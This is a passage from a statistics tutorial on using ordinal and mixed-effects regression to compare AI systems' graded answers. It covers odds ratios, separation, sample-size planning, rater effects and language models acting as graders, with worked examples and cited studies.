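3. Suppose that e follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one. The probability that e is at or below any value z is then 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).
4. Putting threshold k minus b in place of z and taking the logarithm of the odds gives

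log(P(grade at most k) / P(grade above k)) = threshold k − b

The left-hand side is the logit of P(grade at most k). For system B, b is zero and only the threshold remains.

The odds of a grade above k are exp(b − threshold k) for system A and exp(−threshold k) for system B. Dividing the first by the second cancels the threshold and leaves an odds ratio of exp(b). This ratio is the same for every k, so a single number describes the difference between the systems. This is an assumption of the regression model, and real grades may not fit it.

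Latent quality has no natural zero or unit. The regression sets system B's centre at 0 and uses a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.81, so the shift and the thresholds only have meaning relative to that spread. A shift of 0.69 doesn't measure how good the answers are in absolute terms.

### A four-level example

Suppose the thresholds are −2, 0 and 1.5. The probability that system B gets a poor grade is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 0.12. The probability of moderate or lower is 0.50, which leaves 0.38 for moderate alone. If the odds ratio for system A is 2, the shift is log 2, or 0.69. Subtracting the shift from each threshold gives −2.69, −0.69 and 0.81, and the same calculation then gives system A's probabilities.

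| Grade | System B | System A |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Good | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Excellent | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Out of 100 answers, system A would have about 6 fewer poor and 11 fewer moderate ones, 4 more good and 13 more excellent. The cumulative odds double at each level:

| Event | Odds for system B | Odds for system A |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or better | 7.39 | 14.78 |
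| Good or better | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Excellent | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The share of answers that receive a middle grade doesn't reliably show which system is better. Here the share graded "good" rises from 32% to 36%, but with an odds ratio of 6 it would fall to 28%, because so many answers would be graded "excellent" instead.

An odds ratio of 2 means that, wherever we cut the scale, the odds of a grade above the cut are twice as high for system A. People sometimes misread this as "twice the odds of moving up one grade". No answer moves, since the two systems wrote different answers, and the ratio compares all grades above the cut with all grades below it, not one grade with the next. If we look only at answers graded good or excellent, the odds of excellent are 1.50 times as high for system A. The corresponding ratio is 1.59 for good against moderate and 1.33 for moderate against poor. On a scale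 coded 1 to 4, system A's average is only 0.35 of a level higher.

### Estimating thresholds and shift together

In practice we know the grades and must estimate the thresholds and the shift. Suppose raters have graded 100 answers from each system, and the counts from poor to excellent are 12, 38, 32 and 18 for system B and 6, 27, 36 and 31 for system A. Any choice of thresholds and shift gives a probability for each of these 200 grades. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and maximum likelihood estimation finds the thresholds and shift that maximize it. Software maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the same estimates.

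The search has to adjust all four numbers together, because both systems' grades help determine the thresholds and the best thresholds depend on the shift. The highest log-likelihood is −254.86, at a shift of 0.72, compared with −258.68 when we fix the shift at zero. A shift of 0.72 is an odds ratio of 2.05, slightly above 2 because the counts are whole numbers. The likelihood-ratio test doubles the difference in log-likelihood, which gives 7.6 and a p-value of about 0.006.

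The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.4. A binary regression on "good or better" would give 1.1 to 3.6 from the same answers. The ordinal regression is more precise because it uses all three cut-offs. *Modelling ordinal outcomes*, a teaching page, shows the same gain in precision with simulated data on how carefully 345 researchers checked their statistical assumptions. The page compares those who do not teach statistics with those who do. Three separate binary regressions give odds ratios of 0.43, 0.37 and 0.32 for more careful checking. The ordinal regression gives 0.37, with a narrower interval than any of the three.

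Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* describes how one program carries out the search. The program starts with a shift of zero and evenly spread thresholds, uses the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood to choose each step, and halves any step that overshoots. John Pratt and Jim Burridge each proved in 1981 that the log-likelihood of the basic regression model has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck.

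In Christensen's main example, nine judges rated the bitterness of wine from 1 to 5, giving 72 ratings. The regression has one term for temperature and another for contact between the juice and the grape skins. With temperature held fixed, the odds of a more bitter rating were 4.61 times as high with skin contact. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.9 to 12.1. It comes from the profile likelihood, which re-estimates the other parameters for each candidate value of the skin-contact effect. Christensen prefers this method to the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The analysis treats the 72 ratings as independent, even though each judge supplied eight of them.

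### Which way the sign points

Programs differ in whether they subtract the shift from the thresholds or add it. Agresti demonstrates this with data on 802 patients who had bleeding around the brain and received one of four doses of a drug. Doctors graded their outcomes on five levels, from death to good recovery. For each step up in dose, SAS and the VGAM package for R report a coefficient of −0.175, while Stata and R's polr function report +0.175. The fit is the same, but the SAS and VGAM coefficient describes the odds of a worse outcome, which are multiplied by 0.84 with each step, and the Stata and polr coefficient describes the odds of a better one, which are multiplied by 1.19.

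The order of the grades can also reverse the meaning of the coefficient's sign. In a worked example from the University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data*, the levels run from very good to poor, so a beneficial treatment has a negative coefficient in polr. The scoliosis study's scale, on which 1 is excellent, would have the same effect. The safest check is to compare the odds ratio with the raw percentages. If system A has more excellent grades and fewer poor ones, its odds ratio for a better grade should be above 1.

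### Comparing several systems

With more than two systems, we pick one as the reference and set its shift to zero. Each of the others has its own shift, and all systems share the same thresholds. To compare any two systems, we subtract one shift from the other and take the exponential of the difference. If system A has a shift of 0.9 and system C a shift of 0.5, the odds of a better grade are exp(0.4), or 1.49, times as high for A as for C.

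The choice of reference group doesn't affect the fit, but it determines which comparisons appear in the output. Agresti also analyses the four doses as separate groups. With placebo as the reference, the log odds of a better outcome are higher by 0.12, 0.32 and 0.52 for the low, medium and high doses, and only the high dose differs clearly from placebo. With the high dose as the reference, the output shows that both placebo (p = 0.003) and the low dose (p = 0.03) differ from it, and the second of these comparisons doesn't appear when placebo is the reference.

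It is better to request every comparison of interest explicitly, because the standard error of a difference between two shifts depends on how their estimates vary together and can't be worked out from the two standard errors alone. Christensen points to emmeans, an R package that calculates these comparisons from the fitted regression. Syiem and Velloso found this approach in only 3 of the 309 pairwise comparisons in their sample of human-computer interaction research.

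Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If five systems were equally good and the tests of their ten pairs were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests that share systems are not independent, so the true chance is somewhat different but still far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For the six pairs of doses, it raises 0.003 to about 0.02 and 0.03 to about 0.16, so only the p-value for placebo against the high dose remains below 0.05.

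Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on. Researchers can also reduce the number of tests by choosing in advance which pairs to compare. A company that only wants to know whether each of four new systems beats its current one needs four of the ten possible comparisons.

### When a system receives only top grades

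Suppose all 20 of system A's answers are excellent, while system B has 2 poor, 8 moderate, 6 good and 4 excellent. Increasing A's shift always makes A's excellent grades more probable and doesn't change the probability of B's grades. The likelihood therefore keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches, so the shift has no finite estimate. Statisticians call this separation. It also occurs when two systems overlap in only one grade, for example if A has only good and excellent answers and B has nothing above good.

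Software may still print an estimate, because the search stops once further steps hardly change the likelihood. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example of a misleading estimate, from a binary regression predicting who had visited a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the annual fee had also visited. The program reported a coefficient of 15.98 for paying the fee (an odds ratio of almost 9 million), with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst could easily conclude that the fee doesn't matter and drop it from the model, although it predicts visits perfectly.

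The coefficient's p-value is unreliable here because it is calculated by dividing the coefficient by its standard error, and neither number is meaningful. A likelihood-ratio test still works because the likelihood has a finite limit. In the invented example with 20 answers per system, the test gives a statistic of 33.8 and a p-value far below 0.001. The grades clearly show that A is better, but they don't set an upper limit on how much better.

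Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove a general condition for when a finite estimate exists, which covers cumulative regression and many related methods. Their R package divoRce checks this condition with linear programming and identifies the terms and observations that prevent a finite estimate. For a simple comparison of systems, a table of grades is usually enough to spot the problem, but it can be much harder to see when the regression includes many topics or raters.

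One remedy for infinite estimates is bias reduction, which adjusts the estimating equations. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) reviews this use, and *Median bias reduction in cumulative link models* (2020) applies one version to ordinal regression. In a binary comparison of two systems, the best-known version amounts to adding half an answer to each cell of the table. If one system has 20 excellent answers out of 20 and the other has 4 out of 20, the resulting odds ratio is about 150. This number is finite, but it depends heavily on the added half answers. Reporting the raw counts and a lower limit for the odds ratio seems more informative than treating 150 as a measurement.

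### Probit and other ordinal regressions

If latent quality follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the same derivation gives the cumulative probit model. The shift is then measured in standard deviations of latent quality, and its exponential is not an odds ratio. In the four-level example, an odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. Logit coefficients tend to be 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as probit ones.

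The data can rarely show whether the logit or the probit version is right. Agresti fitted both to survey answers on religion and education from about 49,000 Americans. The coefficients were −0.345 for logit and −0.206 for probit, and the two models fit almost equally well. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether readers want an odds ratio or a difference in standard deviations.

Adjacent-category regression, one of two other families that compare the grades differently, models the odds of one grade against the next one down and usually assumes the same odds ratio at each step. Here "twice the odds of the next grade up" would be correct if it refers only to answers with one of those two grades. Over the three steps from poor to excellent, a ratio of 2 per step multiplies to 8.

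A sequential regression, also called a continuation-ratio model, treats the scale as a series of steps. At each step, it models the odds that an answer goes beyond a grade, among the answers that have reached that grade. Answers that pass the first step are moderate or better, those that pass the second are good or better, and so on.

These methods can give different odds ratios for the same data. Agresti compares tonsil size, graded on three levels, between carriers and non-carriers of a streptococcus bacterium in a sample of 1,398 people. The odds ratio for larger tonsils is 1.83 in the cumulative regression, 1.70 in the sequential one and 1.54 in the adjacent-category one. All three regressions fit well, but their odds ratios measure different things, so a reader needs to know which method produced a ratio before comparing it with one from another study.

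Cumulative regression suits most grading, where raters form an overall impression of quality and then choose a level. Unlike with the other two methods, merging good and excellent into one level leaves the true odds ratio unchanged if the regression model holds. This makes results from scales with different numbers of levels easier to compare.

Sequential regression makes sense when raters follow a fixed series of checks, such as looking first for dangerous errors, then asking whether the answer needs clarifying, and finally looking for small slips. The hip study's four descriptions could work this way, though nothing shows that its surgeons graded in that order. Adjacent-category regression is useful when the distinction between two particular grades matters. It also works when researchers select answers by grade, for example by taking 50 poor and 50 excellent answers from an archive to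 see which systems wrote them. Such sampling distorts the cumulative odds but does not distort the adjacent-category ratios.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Whitehead (1993), in *Sample size calculations for ordered categorical data*, gave a formula for planning a comparison of two groups under proportional odds. White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023), in *artcat*, restate it. With equal numbers of answers from each system, it becomes

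total answers = 12 × (z1 + z2)² / ((log odds ratio)² × (1 − S))

Here z1 is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z2 is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the assumed odds ratio is true. For each grade, the two systems' probabilities are averaged and the average is cubed. S is the sum of these cubes.

In the four-level example, the averages are 0.091, 0.325, 0.338 and 0.245, so S is 0.089. The square of 1.96 + 0.84 is about 7.85, and the square of log 2 is 0.480. The total is 12 × 7.85 / (0.480 × 0.911), or about 215, which means 108 independent answers per system. Changing one feature of the plan at a time gives:

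| Plan | Answers per system |
|---|---|
| Odds ratio 2, 80% power | 108 |
| 90% power | 144 |
| Odds ratio 1.5 | 316 |
| Odds ratio 3 | 43 |
| Only "good or better" recorded | 135 |
| Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons | 183 |

The factor 1 − S measures how much information the scale provides. It is close to 1 when answers are spread over many grades and small when most get the same one. Comparing systems that mostly earn top grades therefore takes more answers. If 90% of all answers were excellent and the rest good, the factor would be 0.27, and detecting an odds ratio of 2 would take more than three times as many answers as in the example.

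The formula is an approximation, but it performs well in published checks. The University of Virginia Library reworked Whitehead's example, which has a scale from very good to poor, an odds ratio of 2.43 and 90% power, and calculated that it needed 187 participants in total. In 500 simulated experiments with 188 participants, 92% gave a significant result. White and colleagues developed a more accurate method that also handles odds ratios that vary between levels. For a trial of an influenza treatment with six outcome levels, it gave a total of 322 participants, compared with 320 from Whitehead's formula. Their method also covers non-inferiority studies, which a company could use to show that a cheaper system is not much worse than its current one.

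The choice of test makes little difference to the sample size in this example. *Minimising sample size across analysis strategies in preclinical research* (2026) gives matching formulas for the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks. They yield 110 and 111 answers per system. The paper describes its results as sizes per group, but the formulas give the total for both groups, so anyone who follows that description will collect twice as many answers as necessary.

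All these figures assume independent grades. When several raters grade the same answer, their grades tend to be similar, so each extra grade adds less information. Tu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials*, multiply the sample size by 1 + r(m − 1), where m is the number of grades in each cluster (here, each answer) and r is the correlation between their ranks. With three raters per answer and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so the example needs 216 grades per system instead of 108. At three grades per answer, that takes 72 answers instead of 108.

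Many published comparisons are much smaller than this. The hip study had 26 answers per system. If those answers were independent and the grades were spread as in the example, the study would have about 28% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and would reach 80% power only for an odds ratio of about 4. However, all five systems answered the same 26 questions, and an analysis that compares them question by question can have more power than the formula gives.

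## Allowing for shared questions and differences between raters

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that grades are independent, but grades that share a question, a rater or an answer tend to be similar. Ignoring this dependence often makes confidence intervals too narrow, though it can also make them too wide.

### How dependence changes the standard error

Suppose a system answers 60 questions and three raters grade each answer, which gives 180 grades with a standard deviation of 1. If the grades were independent, the standard error of the system's mean would be 1/√180, or 0.075. But if grades of the same answer have a correlation of 0.5, the average of three grades has a variance of (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 0.67, instead of 0.33. The standard error over 60 answers is then √(0.67/60), or 0.105. Assuming independence therefore makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4, and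 a "95%" interval based on it would contain the true mean only about 83% of the time.

Comparing two systems on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because part of the variation in grades cancels out. If the two systems' grades on the same question have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference is about 23% smaller than it would be with separate sets of questions. An analysis that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated misses this gain in precision.

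Differences in strictness also cancel out if every rater grades every answer, but an uneven split of the answers between raters can bias the comparison. Suppose two systems are equally good. A lenient rater gives 80% of either system's answers a grade of good or better, and a strict rater gives 50%. The lenient rater grades 80% of system A's answers and 20% of system B's, and the strict rater grades the rest. Then 74% of A's answers and 56% of B's are graded good or better, and the odds ratio is 2.2 when it should be 1. Adjusting for the rater removes this bias as long as each rater grades some answers from both systems. If one rater grades only A and the other only B, there is no way to separate the raters' strictness from the systems' quality.

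### The cumulative mixed model

A mixed model adds a term for each thing that several grades share. With x equal to 1 for system A and 0 for system B, the cumulative version is

log(P(grade at most k) / P(grade above k)) = threshold k − (b·x + question + rater + answer)

The question term is positive for questions that tend to earn high grades and negative for those that tend to earn low grades. The rater term is positive for generous raters and negative for strict ones. The answer term is how much better or worse an answer is than we would expect from its system and question. Statisticians call these terms random intercepts. The odds ratio exp(b) now compares the two systems on the same question, with the same rater and equal answer terms.

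The regression model assumes that the question, rater and answer terms each come from their own normal distribution centred on zero, and it estimates the variance of each distribution. This pulls each rater's estimate towards zero, most strongly for raters with few grades, an effect usually called partial pooling. It makes sense because a rater with four harsh grades may have drawn four poor answers, while one with 400 harsh grades is almost certainly strict.

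Giving every question its own ordinary regression term works badly when each question has few grades. If two systems each get one yes-or-no grade per question, for example, the odds ratio estimated this way tends towards the square of the true one, so a true ratio of 2 comes out near 4 even with thousands of questions.

### An example with names instead of answers

Madsen and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to their ratings of names for word lists. Each list represented one concept and corresponds to a question, and each name corresponds to an answer. For each of 34 concepts, raters saw one name from the language model, two written by other people and two decoys from similar concepts, in random order. Nobody rated a name they had written. Eight raters completed a total of 205 sets of five names, which gave 1,025 ratings. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, the human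 names 3.50, and the decoys 2.72 and 2.08, so the raters were clearly paying attention to fit.

The regression had crossed random effects, meaning that each rater judged many concepts and each concept had many raters. It included random intercepts for rater, concept, name and scoring context, presumably the occasion when one rater judged one set. The odds ratio of 2.38 (95% credible interval 1.23 to 4.01) therefore compares the two kinds of name for the same concept and rater.

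A linear mixed model of the same ratings estimated the difference at 0.47 points, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.65. That estimate is about five standard errors from zero, while the ordinal one is less than three. One possible reason is that the ordinal regression had a term for each name, which allows for the chance that other names would have done better or worse. Madsen and colleagues also report a power above 99% for a difference of the size they observed. An estimate less than three standard errors from zero implies a power of roughly 80%, so their figure fits the linear result better than the ordinal one.

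### When the difference itself varies

Random intercepts assume that the gap between two systems is the same for every question and every rater. Random slopes relax this assumption by replacing b·x with

(b + question slope + rater slope)·x

Here b is the average gap, and the slopes measure how far each question or rater departs from it. If b is 0.69 and the question slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the odds ratio is 2 for a typical question and ranges from about 0.75 to 5.3 across the middle 95% of questions. System A does worse than system B on about 8% of all questions.

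Leaving out slopes that matter makes the interval for b too narrow. If three of eight raters happen to like system A's style, hundreds of grades will reflect that taste, but those grades are still evidence from only eight people. Madsen and colleagues fitted a regression without random slopes, so its interval doesn't allow for differences in how much raters like the language model's names.

An early use of a fuller regression is in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). They trained a language model to write consensus statements that people with different political opinions could accept. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote down their opinions on a question and then rated statements from four versions of the system, on a seven-point scale of agreement. The analysis was a "maximal" mixed-effects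 logistic regression, a term for one that includes every random slope the design supports. Each person rated all four versions, so a person can have a slope for the difference between any two of them:

difference for one person = average difference + that person's slope

The full system generated 16 statements and chose the one with the highest predicted approval. Its average advantage over a version that skipped this choice was 0.12 on the log-odds scale (standard error 0.047), or an odds ratio of about 1.13. Training on highly rated statements made a larger difference than prompting with three examples, with a coefficient of 0.40, or an odds ratio of 1.49.

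### What the data cannot separate

Mixed models need enough raters to estimate how much raters vary. Even if we knew the exact strictness of three raters, a 95% interval for the standard deviation among raters in general would run from about half to six times the observed value. With eight raters, it would run from about two thirds to twice the observed value. Software often estimates the variance between three raters as exactly zero, which is easily misread as evidence that they were equally strict. With so few raters, it is usually better to give each one a fixed effect, although the results then describe only those raters.

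When each answer has only a single consensus grade, the model can't include rater terms, and it can't separate the answer term from the random spread that the logistic distribution already includes. It can still include a question term if at least two systems answered each question, as in the hip study. But no regression on consensus grades can show how a different panel would have graded the same answers.

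A related problem arises when each system answers each question only once. If system A does unusually well on question 7, the question may suit the system, or the answer may have been lucky. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a better or worse answer the next time. Question slopes and answer terms then describe the same variation, so nobody can tell how much of it would disappear if the system tried again.

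More raters don't solve this problem. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, with language models playing both the counsellor and the client. Three versions of the counsellor each held one session with each of six clients, and eight to ten experts rated every session. The experts scored GPT-4-turbo 0.83 points higher for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, when it followed a structured prompt instead of a minimal one. But with only one session per pair of counsellor and client, the ratings can't show how a second session would have gone. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to these 18 sessions.

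One answer per question can give a sound interval for a system's average performance. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool, an analysis that allows for variation between questions also accounts for the randomness in each answer, because each question gets a newly generated answer. One answer doesn't show how much a system's answers to the same question vary, which matters more when someone wants to know whether the system would answer a particular question safely every time. Measuring that variation requires several answers to the same question, for at least some of the questions.

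### Conditional and marginal odds ratios

Adding random intercepts tends to raise the odds ratio even when the simpler analysis was unbiased. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and both systems answer all of them.

| Questions | System A, good or better | System B, good or better | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 4.0 |
| All | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |

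The odds ratio is 4 for easy questions and 4 for hard ones, but 2.6 for all of them together. Both values are correct, since both systems answered the same mix of questions. The conditional odds ratio, 4, applies to a question of given difficulty, and the marginal odds ratio, 2.6, applies to the whole pool.

Latent quality helps explain the gap. Pooling easy and hard questions spreads out each system's latent quality but leaves the distance between the systems the same. An ordinal regression measures that distance relative to the spread, so a wider spread makes it look smaller. A mixed model removes the variation between questions from the spread, so it gives the larger, conditional ratio.

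For normally distributed random intercepts, a good approximation is

marginal log odds ratio = conditional log odds ratio / √(1 + 0.346 × variance)

The variance is the total for all the random intercepts we average over. The constant 0.346 is 1/1.70², where 1.70 is the standard deviation of the normal curve we use as a close approximation to the logistic curve.

| Total variance of the random intercepts | Marginal ratio if the conditional ratio is 2 | Marginal ratio if the conditional ratio is 4 |
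|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 2.45 |

The approximation is less accurate when difficulty doesn't follow a bell curve. For the example with only easy and hard questions, it gives 2.9 instead of 2.6.

A company that wants to know how often its users will get good answers needs the marginal odds ratio or, better still, the percentages themselves. The conditional odds ratio is more useful for estimating how changing the system affects the answer to a given question. Neither is more correct, but a ratio of 3 from a mixed model means a smaller overall difference than a ratio of 3 from an ordinary regression. Readers can easily miss this when a paper reports only "adjusted" odds ratios.

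### Resampling the questions

The question-level bootstrap, a form of cluster bootstrap, gives an interval for the marginal odds ratio without assuming that question terms follow a normal distribution. For a study with 26 questions, it works like this:

1. Draw 26 questions at random from the original 26, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all its grades, from every system and every rater.
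3. Fit the ordinary ordinal regression to these grades and record the odds ratio.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the odds ratios.

Resampling whole questions with all their grades, rather than single grades, preserves both the similarity between grades of the same answer and the advantage of comparing systems on the same questions.

The method works less well with few questions. For a simple average, the interval is about 7% too narrow with 26 questions and 37% with five. The method also keeps the same raters in every round, so it doesn't show what would happen with other raters.

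The same idea works for other summaries. Madsen and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.62 that the language model's name outscored a human one in a paired comparison, with a cluster bootstrap interval from 0.58 to 0.66.

### Fitting with priors

Standard software finds the most likely variance between raters, then often calculates the odds ratio's interval as if that variance were known exactly. A Bayesian analysis averages over all plausible variances, which matters most when there are few raters. Its prior also keeps the estimates finite when one system receives only top grades.

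The priors should be wide enough to allow realistic values. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the coefficient for the system a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It codes the two systems as +1 and −1, so the log odds ratio is twice the coefficient, and the prior puts 95% of its weight on odds ratios between about 0.02 and 50. With hundreds of grades, this prior will barely affect the comparison of systems, but with three raters, the prior on how much raters vary can matter a good deal. Refitting the model with a different prior shows whether it does.

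Bayesian credible intervals can also support a claim that two systems are about equally good, which a high p-value cannot do. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating log odds ratios between −0.18 and 0.18 (odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20) as too small to matter. If the whole credible interval lies inside this range, the difference is negligible by that standard. The limits are a convention, and for dangerous medical errors a smaller difference might matter.

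### How strict are language models as graders?

When researchers compare systems, they include the rater term only to adjust for differences between raters. The term is the main result when they use language models as graders and want to know how the models' grades compare with people's. A uniformly strict grader has little effect on a comparison of systems if it grades every system's answers. But a grader that favours one system's answers biases the comparison, so the regression also needs a term for each combination of grader and system.

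Educational testing has a long-standing method for this, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on several criteria:

log(P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)) = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold c

This is an adjacent-category regression, and the paper fits it separately to human raters and language models. If each fit has its own zero point, the results show which people are stricter than other people, but not whether people are stricter than language models.

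Analysts in the Rasch tradition want comparisons between answers that don't depend on who graded them. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that they therefore require the data to fit the regression model, whereas most statisticians would change the model if it fit poorly.

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compares ten language models with human experts as raters on two writing tasks. ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at rating accurately, consistently and without rater effects such as undue strictness. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, the researchers caution that the sample was too small to rank the systems.

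Dubois and colleagues place human and language model graders on one scale. Each grader's term comes from a normal distribution, with one mean for people and another for language models. The difference between the means shows whether language models are generally stricter, and the individual terms show which graders are unusual.

Their framework can also explain poor agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially after they removed each grader's estimated strictness. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better and disagreed about how high to grade them. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how strict real language models are.

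### Bridge: what a grader rewards

A single strictness term can't show which features of an answer a language model values differently from people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, address this with a framework called Bridge. It gives people and the language model separate thresholds and assumes that

grader's latent score = β × human latent score + γ × features of the answer

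The features include length, sentiment and formatting. A negative γ for length means that, of two answers that people value equally, the language model gives the longer one a lower score. The fitting has three steps:

1. Find the probability that the language model gives each possible grade, either from its output probabilities or by asking it 50 times.
2. Find the thresholds and latent scores that best reproduce those probabilities.
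3. Fit an ordinal regression that predicts the human grades from the latent scores and the features.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six language models as graders on about 2,780 answers with five-level human grades, and on 5,000 questions where users had chosen between two answers or declared a tie. For length, γ was negative for all six graders in both data sets, ranging from −0.39 to −0.83 per standard deviation of length in the graded data. This contradicts the common view that language models favour long answers more than people do. The users may have overvalued length, or the graders may have undervalued it, and the regression can't show which. As with the earlier results on answer length, the coefficients are only associations.

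The framework can also correct a language model's grades. When it was fitted to 20 to 320 human grades, even without any features, the corrected grades predicted new human grades better than the raw ones did. A small human sample is therefore useful even when a language model does most of the grading.

### Grades for infection-control messages

*LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* (Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues, 2026) used a mixed model to compare the scores given by three language models with those given by human experts. Each grader scored 101 health messages, which language models had written in English or Italian, from 1 to 5 in five domains, including reliability and persuasiveness. Three experts had rated the messages for an earlier study, but the regression used only one human score for each message in each domain.

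| Grader | Scores of 4 or 5 | Odds ratio against experts, ordinary regression | Odds ratio against experts, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 36% | – | – |
| Claude | 58% | 2.83 | 3.92 |
| ChatGPT | 61% | 3.07 | 4.35 |
| Gemini | 63% | 3.92 | 5.73 |

The mixed model added a term for the domain and random intercepts for the message and for the system that wrote it. The estimated difference between language models and experts grew, as we would expect when conditional odds ratios replace marginal ones. Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest instead that the ordinary regression had masked an even stronger difference, but all the graders scored the same messages in the same domains, so there was no imbalance for the adjustment to correct.

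The random intercepts had variances of 0.616 and 0.163. Dividing the log odds ratios by √(1 + 0.346 × 0.779), or 1.13, reduces the odds ratios from 3.92 to 3.36 and from 5.73 to 4.71. The random intercepts therefore account for about half of the rise on the log scale. The domain term probably explains most of the rest, because separating easy domains from hard ones raises the odds ratio in the same way.

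The overall ratios also hide large differences between domains. Gemini's odds of giving a higher score were 83 times the experts' for a message's contribution to fighting antimicrobial resistance, but only 0.40 times the experts' for information quality. Di Pumpo and colleagues warn against taking the largest ratios literally, since some scores were rare or absent in some domains. Even so, Gemini was more lenient than the experts in the first domain and stricter in the second, so a single strictness value would describe it poorly.

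Other evidence on generosity is mixed. The conference paper *Judging the Judges* reports that a language model was as strict overall as a human expert when grading student writing. In the counselling study, all four language models scored overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on the five-point scale.

Kiuchi and colleagues also had each language model score every session three times. The intraclass correlation between repeated scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the grader and the quality scored. These repeats measure variation in the grading, not in the counselling sessions. Consistent scores did not guarantee agreement with the experts, since a grader can be too generous by the same amount every time.

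The size of the gap also depended on which quality was being rated. Claude Opus 4.8's average score was 1.17 points above the experts' for overall quality, but within 0.1 points of theirs for partnership with the client and for drawing out the client's own reasons to change. Subtracting 1.17 points from all of its scores would therefore correct the average for overall quality but make the other two averages too low.

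## Surveys and simulations on treating grades as numbers

Subtracting 1.17 points from all of a grader's scores makes sense only if a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Averaging grades, or comparing averages with a t-test, relies on the same assumption. An analysis that treats grades as numbers with equal steps is called a metric analysis. Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether it does harm.

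### What researchers do

Syiem and Velloso searched the 2024 papers of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, for mentions of questionnaires or Likert scales. They drew 100 of the 558 results at random and kept 94. These papers contained 28 regression analyses of ordinal data, of which 10 used a cumulative model and 13 used linear regression, with or without random effects.

Hypothesis tests were far more common. Of the 527 that Syiem and Velloso could classify, 319 (61%) assumed equal steps. About half of these were t-tests, analyses of variance (ANOVA) and similar methods. The other 154 were tests that many researchers use to avoid such assumptions. One is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems on the same questions. It subtracts one grade from the other before ranking the differences, so a rise from 1 to 3 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. The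 total of 319 is slightly too high because it includes three comparisons based on logistic or cumulative regressions. Without them, the share is 60%.

Other fields rely on metric analysis even more. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked up every article that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals and found that all those that analysed ordinal data used a metric method. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, cite a 2019 review that found the same practice in up to 84% of papers on computer-generated text. None of these surveys shows how often using a metric method led to a wrong conclusion.

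Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, had four surgeons grade four chatbots' answers to 25 questions about preventing infections after surgery. They justify reporting means by "the equidistance of the 5-point Likert scale", but whether the points on such a scale are equally spaced is disputed. They then tested for differences with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which uses only ranks and treats the four sets of answers as unrelated, although all the chatbots answered the same questions.

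The averages in that study also don't show how often answers were bad. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 3.40 for the accuracy of its recommendations, while the other three chatbots averaged between 4.14 and 4.30. Eight of Gemini's 25 answers scored below 3, compared with one each for ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

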